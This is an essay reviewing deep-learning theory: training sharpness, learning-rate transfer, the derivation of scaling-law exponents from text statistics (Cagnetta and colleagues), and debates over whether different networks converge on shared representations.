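If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the step overshoots and ends further from the minimum than it began. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness typically climbs to this limit and hovers there, yet the error continues to fall. Their networks went through all the training data at every step, which large models do not do. Theorists have since worked out much of the reason. Once the weights start to swing back and forth, the shape of the error surface pushes them towards flatter regions.

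Theory has helped engineers choose the settings for training. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would otherwise have to search for it again at every size, which is very expensive for the largest networks. Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to find a way of scaling the settings that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as width grows. Engineers can now find the rate on a small network and use it on a large one.

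The remaining evidence is that very different networks often end up alike. Diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise from a random pattern, are one example. In 2024 Huijie Zhang and colleagues reported that diffusion models with different architectures turned the same starting noise into nearly identical pictures.

These results make it hard to maintain that training has no laws, though each covers a small part of the subject. Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little role in the everyday training of networks. They want researchers to state openly where learning mechanics stops working, and they expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. Stating these limits makes researchers less likely to dismiss every failure of the theory as an unimportant detail.

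One objection is that able people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that some of the phenomena to explain appeared only in the last few years, and that many more people now work on them. In effect, they claim that past searches were unlikely to succeed, so their failure would be weak evidence that no theory exists. Other critics think that today's theories deal with objects far too primitive to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full explanation will take a long time, but point out that partial theories, like the one for learning rates, are already useful for large models.

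They also consider whether AI systems will understand themselves before people do, but they think people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs. They also think people will need a theory they can follow in order to supervise AI. Their forecast about who will make the breakthroughs could be wrong without affecting whether a theory exists, though people might be unable to follow a theory that an AI found first.

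They respond to calls for a theory of data instead by saying that the field needs both. This is a significant concession, because the most precise prediction so far about how language models learn depends mainly on measurements of text.

### What predictable error implies

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its test loss is the average of $-\ln p$ on text that it has not seen before, where $p$ is the probability that it gave to the token that came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls in a very regular way as engineers increase the training data, the number of weights or the computing power, as long as the other two are not holding the model back. For data, the usual form of such a scaling law is

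$$L(P) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}},$$

where $P$ is the number of training tokens, $A$ is a constant, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much data the model had, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the rest of the loss, the excess, disappears. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, ten times as much data removes about a fifth of the excess, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much.

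Companies use these laws to decide how large a model to build before paying to train it. But nobody chose the exponents, and no theory yet predicts them reliably across realistic settings. Simon and colleagues write that the predictability of the loss "strongly suggests that a simple underlying explanation remains to be found".

They are probably right that there is an explanation to find. If the loss depended on thousands of unrelated accidents, it would be unlikely to follow one curve while the amount of data grew many times over. But an average can be regular even when the things it averages have little in common. Insurers can predict quite closely how many people in a large country will die next year, although those people will die of thousands of different causes. That regularity has a simple explanation, but it doesn't tell us what causes people to die.

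Eric Michaud, one of the fourteen, proposed an explanation of this kind with other colleagues in 2023. Suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, that a network learns the most useful ones first, and that the $k$-th most useful skill matters in proportion to $1/k^2$. After the network has learned $n$ skills, its remaining error is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}.$$

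Doubling the number of skills therefore halves the excess, and the curve is smooth. (Skills whose usefulness falls off at a different rate give a different exponent.) Yet the mind in this model could be just a long list of unrelated tricks, with the most used ones first. It would obey a scaling law as well as a mind built on a few principles would. So scaling laws show that something about the average is simple, but they are weak evidence that intelligence has a compact theory. A theory that predicted the exponents from separate measurements would be much better evidence, at least about learning.

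### Deriving an exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, claim to have the first theory that does this for modern language models trained on real text. It covers the data-limited regime, in which the network is large enough and trains for long enough that only a shortage of text holds it back. Their idea is that a model can use a word far back in the text only if it has seen enough examples to learn how words that far apart are related. More data therefore lets it make use of a longer stretch of text. The derivation has five steps, which leave out constant factors:

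1. Measure how strongly tokens $n$ places apart are related. For every pair of tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$, take the probability that $\nu$ appears $n$ places after $\mu$, and subtract the probability that this would happen by chance: $C_{\mu\nu}(n) = \Pr(X_i = \mu,\, X_{i+n} = \nu) - \Pr(X_i=\mu)\Pr(X_{i+n}=\nu)$. The strength of the strongest pattern in this table falls with distance roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.
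2. Allow for sampling error. Estimates from $P$ tokens have random errors of about $1/\sqrt{P}$, for the same reason that a small opinion poll is less accurate than a large one.
3. Find the longest usable context. The model can detect a pattern only if it is stronger than the random errors, so the limit is where $n^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2}$. This gives $n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
4. Measure how much context helps. Let $H_n$ be the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous $n$ tokens. As $n$ grows, $H_n$ falls towards a limit $H_\infty$, and the difference shrinks roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$.
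5. Put the longest usable context into that formula.

The result is

$$L(P) - H_\infty \;\propto\; \left(P^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The exponent of the scaling law should therefore be $\gamma/(2\beta)$. A large $\beta$ means relations between tokens fade quickly with distance, and a large $\gamma$ means extra context quickly makes the next token easier to predict.

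Cagnetta and colleagues measured both numbers in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained networks on different amounts of each and measured the exponents directly. The measured ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the other margins are standard errors.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
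|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured from the first 5 points of the loss curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured from all the points used | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

For TinyStories, the formula implies that ten times as much data lets a network use about 3.7 times as much context and removes about 35% of the excess loss. For WikiText, the figures are 3.4 times and 28%.

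The agreement is impressive, because nobody adjusted the formula to fit the loss curves, but it is not perfect. The uncertainty in $\beta$ makes the predicted range for WikiText so broad that the measured exponent would probably have fallen within it anyway. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts downwards as the fit includes larger training sets, and with all twelve points the predicted and measured ranges barely overlap. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the usable context approaches the most text that a network can read at once, which may explain the drift.

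Each context length $n$ has its own loss curve, because learning to use a longer context takes more data. The theory also makes the more demanding prediction that these curves should coincide when the loss is multiplied by $n^{\gamma}$ and the amount of data is divided by $n^{2\beta}$. They did in most of the experiments. The exception was a network modelled on Meta's LLaMA, whose curves matched best with a $\beta$ of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Using that value would raise the predicted exponent to 0.25, but the network's overall loss still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

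The value of $\beta$ comes from counting tokens, but nobody can measure $\gamma$ that way, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows more than 500 billion different three-token contexts. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained networks much like the ones whose progress they wanted to predict, which could make the argument circular. However, they got similar values from several designs, including a program that looks up matching passages in the text. A 2016 study that used data compression, mostly on news articles, found 0.23. So $\gamma$ is probably a property of the text and not of the networks.

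The formula contains two numbers about the text and none about the network, because it takes for granted that the network quickly learns to make good use of whatever context it can detect. If the errors it makes within that context shrink only as $P^{-\delta}$, the exponent becomes

$$\min\left\{\delta,\; \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}\right\}.$$

In a TinyStories network, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, the errors did shrink faster than the theory requires. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for programs that just count sequences of words, because the number of possible contexts grows rapidly as they get longer. The theory assumes that deep networks avoid this problem, but a theory of intelligence would have to explain how they do it.

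The experiments were also small. Even the largest networks had fewer than a billion weights, and the usable context was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Companies train their leading models on trillions of tokens and let them process over 100,000 at once. Nobody yet knows whether the formula holds at that scale. The formula also doesn't predict how the loss depends on a network's size or computing budget.

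Other explanations of scaling laws put less weight on the text. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports power laws even when networks learn from data with no explicit power law in it, such as random walks on graphs, which move from point to point along randomly chosen links. If so, the general shape of scaling laws may come partly from how networks learn, even if the text determines the exponent in the cases that Cagnetta and colleagues studied. One way to test the text's role would be to shuffle the sentences of each article, which should weaken the relations between distant words and so change the exponent by the amount that the formula predicts.

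The formula may not limit every learner, either. In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks can learn from less data than transformers need. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that some undiscovered method might do the same with real language.

### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

Networks may also represent what they have learned in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and increasingly so. A network encodes a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so researchers can measure how far apart it places any two items. Huh and colleagues reported that as vision models and language models get larger, these distances become more similar across models. A language model trained only on text might place descriptions of robins and sparrows close together,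 just as a vision model does with photographs of them. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato, who held that an ideal reality lies behind appearances.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this trend is spurious, because larger models score as more alike even when they have nothing in common. One reason is their width, which is how many numbers they use to describe each item. Suppose two unrelated models each describe 1,024 items with 8,192 numbers per item. With so many more numbers than items, some patterns in the two models will match by chance. For several popular similarity measures, this chance score grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of numbers per item to items, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the paper's comparisons.

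Depth causes a similar error. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer models give 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired each picture with a random caption, calculated the similarity again, including the search for the best layers, and repeated this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled trials exceed, $\tau$, becomes the new zero:

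$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

If the original score $s$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.5, for instance, the corrected score is only 0.2.

One measure hardly needs correcting for width. It asks which $k$ items each model places nearest to a given item, and what share of them the two models have in common. If the models are unrelated, each neighbour in one model has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbour in the other, where $n$ is the number of items. With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}025$, this is

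$$\frac{10}{1{,}024} \approx 1\%,$$

however many numbers the models use for each item. (Gröger and colleagues had 1,024 items, which makes no practical difference.)

They then repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues on 204 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model. Before the correction, a common measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. The correction reduced this to 0.45, while the correlation for the measure based on neighbours stayed near 0.85. So more capable models agree more about which items are near neighbours, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements are becoming more alike. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student, and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Their correction looks sound, though 0.45 is still some distance from zero, and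 all the language models they tested date from 2023 or earlier.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this comparison confused scale with dependence on distance. The measure that survived the correction was local and used only which items are related, while the measures that failed were global and depended on the distances between items. To separate the two factors, the paper used a global measure that ignores distances. It counted the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items together.

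All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and the agreement generally rose with the size of the models. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight if the models disagreed about its length. A link whose two lengths are $D_X$ and $D_Y$, measured relative to the distances in each model, counts as

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\left|\ln D_X - \ln D_Y\right|}{\tau}\right),$$

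where $\tau$ now controls how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, as 0.39 when $\tau$ is 0.1, and as almost nothing when $\tau$ is 0.01. The average agreement between trees fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original value at these settings. Agreement about neighbours fell almost identically. Some fall was inevitable, because a stricter comparison penalises every mismatch more. But the tendency of larger models to agree more also faded, which did not follow from the method. The researchers found the same pattern with videos and text.

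They conclude that networks increasingly agree about which things are related, at both large and small scales, but agree much less about how far apart those things are. The evidence about distances is convincing, but the evidence about scale is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two models that agree about near neighbours will therefore tend to have similar trees, even if their larger arrangements differ. This may partly explain why the two kinds of agreement correlated at 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

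### Shared data, a shared world or shared principles

Even if networks converge, they may do so because people trained them on similar material. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the data as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement. Some of the vision models learned from captioned pictures, which gave them some of the same information as language models. But others learned from pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden parts, and they also agreed with language models more than chance would explain, so the networks don't need to have seen the same text. Their training data still share a human source, since people chose what to photograph and what to write about.

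Trained networks may also share structure because they learn about the same world. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one work in entirely different ways, but they agree about which days were hottest because they measure the same temperatures. Likewise, any system that learns enough about birds may place robins near sparrows, whatever its method. Such agreement would show that the world has regularities to find, but not that all learners find them by the same principles. The similar brain circuits of birds and mammals raise the same difficulty.

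Philosophical critics doubt that agreement between models even shows contact with reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share a structure of meanings but finds no good reason to draw the Platonic conclusion. The argument for that conclusion assumes that pictures and words each preserve everything about the events behind them, so that the same statistics appear in both. Real pictures and captions leave things out: a photograph of a sealed letter does not show what the letter says, and a caption usually omits most of the colours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation. Shuffling the captions guards against chance, but it cannot show whether two models agree because they have learned about the world or because they have picked up the same human habits of description.

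Some evidence points to principles of learning. For deep linear networks, Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang proved in 2025 that the usual training procedure itself pushes different networks towards the same representation. Simon and colleagues cite this result, but also recent evidence that the agreement ultimately comes from structure in the data. They accept that people who study networks may really be studying the data.

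A useful experiment would be to train the same kind of network on several artificial worlds with unrelated contents and check whether the networks still organise what they learn in similar ways, just as networks that learn modular addition tend to use waves. Any similarities that remained could not come from shared photographs or text, although the worlds might still have something more abstract in common.

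### A theory of learning and a theory of intelligence

Simon and colleagues hope that the principles of learning in networks will also help explain biological intelligence. They point out that the theory of flight, which came partly from work on aeroplanes, helped people understand how birds fly. If Sutton is right that only the methods of learning are simple and the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, a theory of learning might make up most of any compact theory of the mind.

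But the loss, which scaling laws predict so well, is a poor measure of intelligence. Suppose that the solution to a hard problem is 1,000 tokens long and that only one of them takes real insight. A model that raises the probability of that token from 1% to 99% has gained an important ability, but its average loss falls by just

$$\frac{\ln 99}{1{,}000} \approx 0.005.$$

Researchers could therefore predict a model's loss very accurately and still not know which problems it can solve. A theory of learning may also explain how a network acquired its abilities without explaining how it uses them on a new problem. Fodor's question of how a mind finds the one relevant fact among everything it knows would remain open.

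Laws of learning in networks may not apply to people. Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to learn a language from examples alone. Cagnetta and colleagues regard the success of language models as decisive evidence that rich linguistic ability can come from data alone. But a twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, and the largest models train on at least ten thousand times as many. Children also learn by seeing, touching and asking questions, which a word count leaves out. Still, a general theory of learning would have to explain why children need so much less language than networks do.
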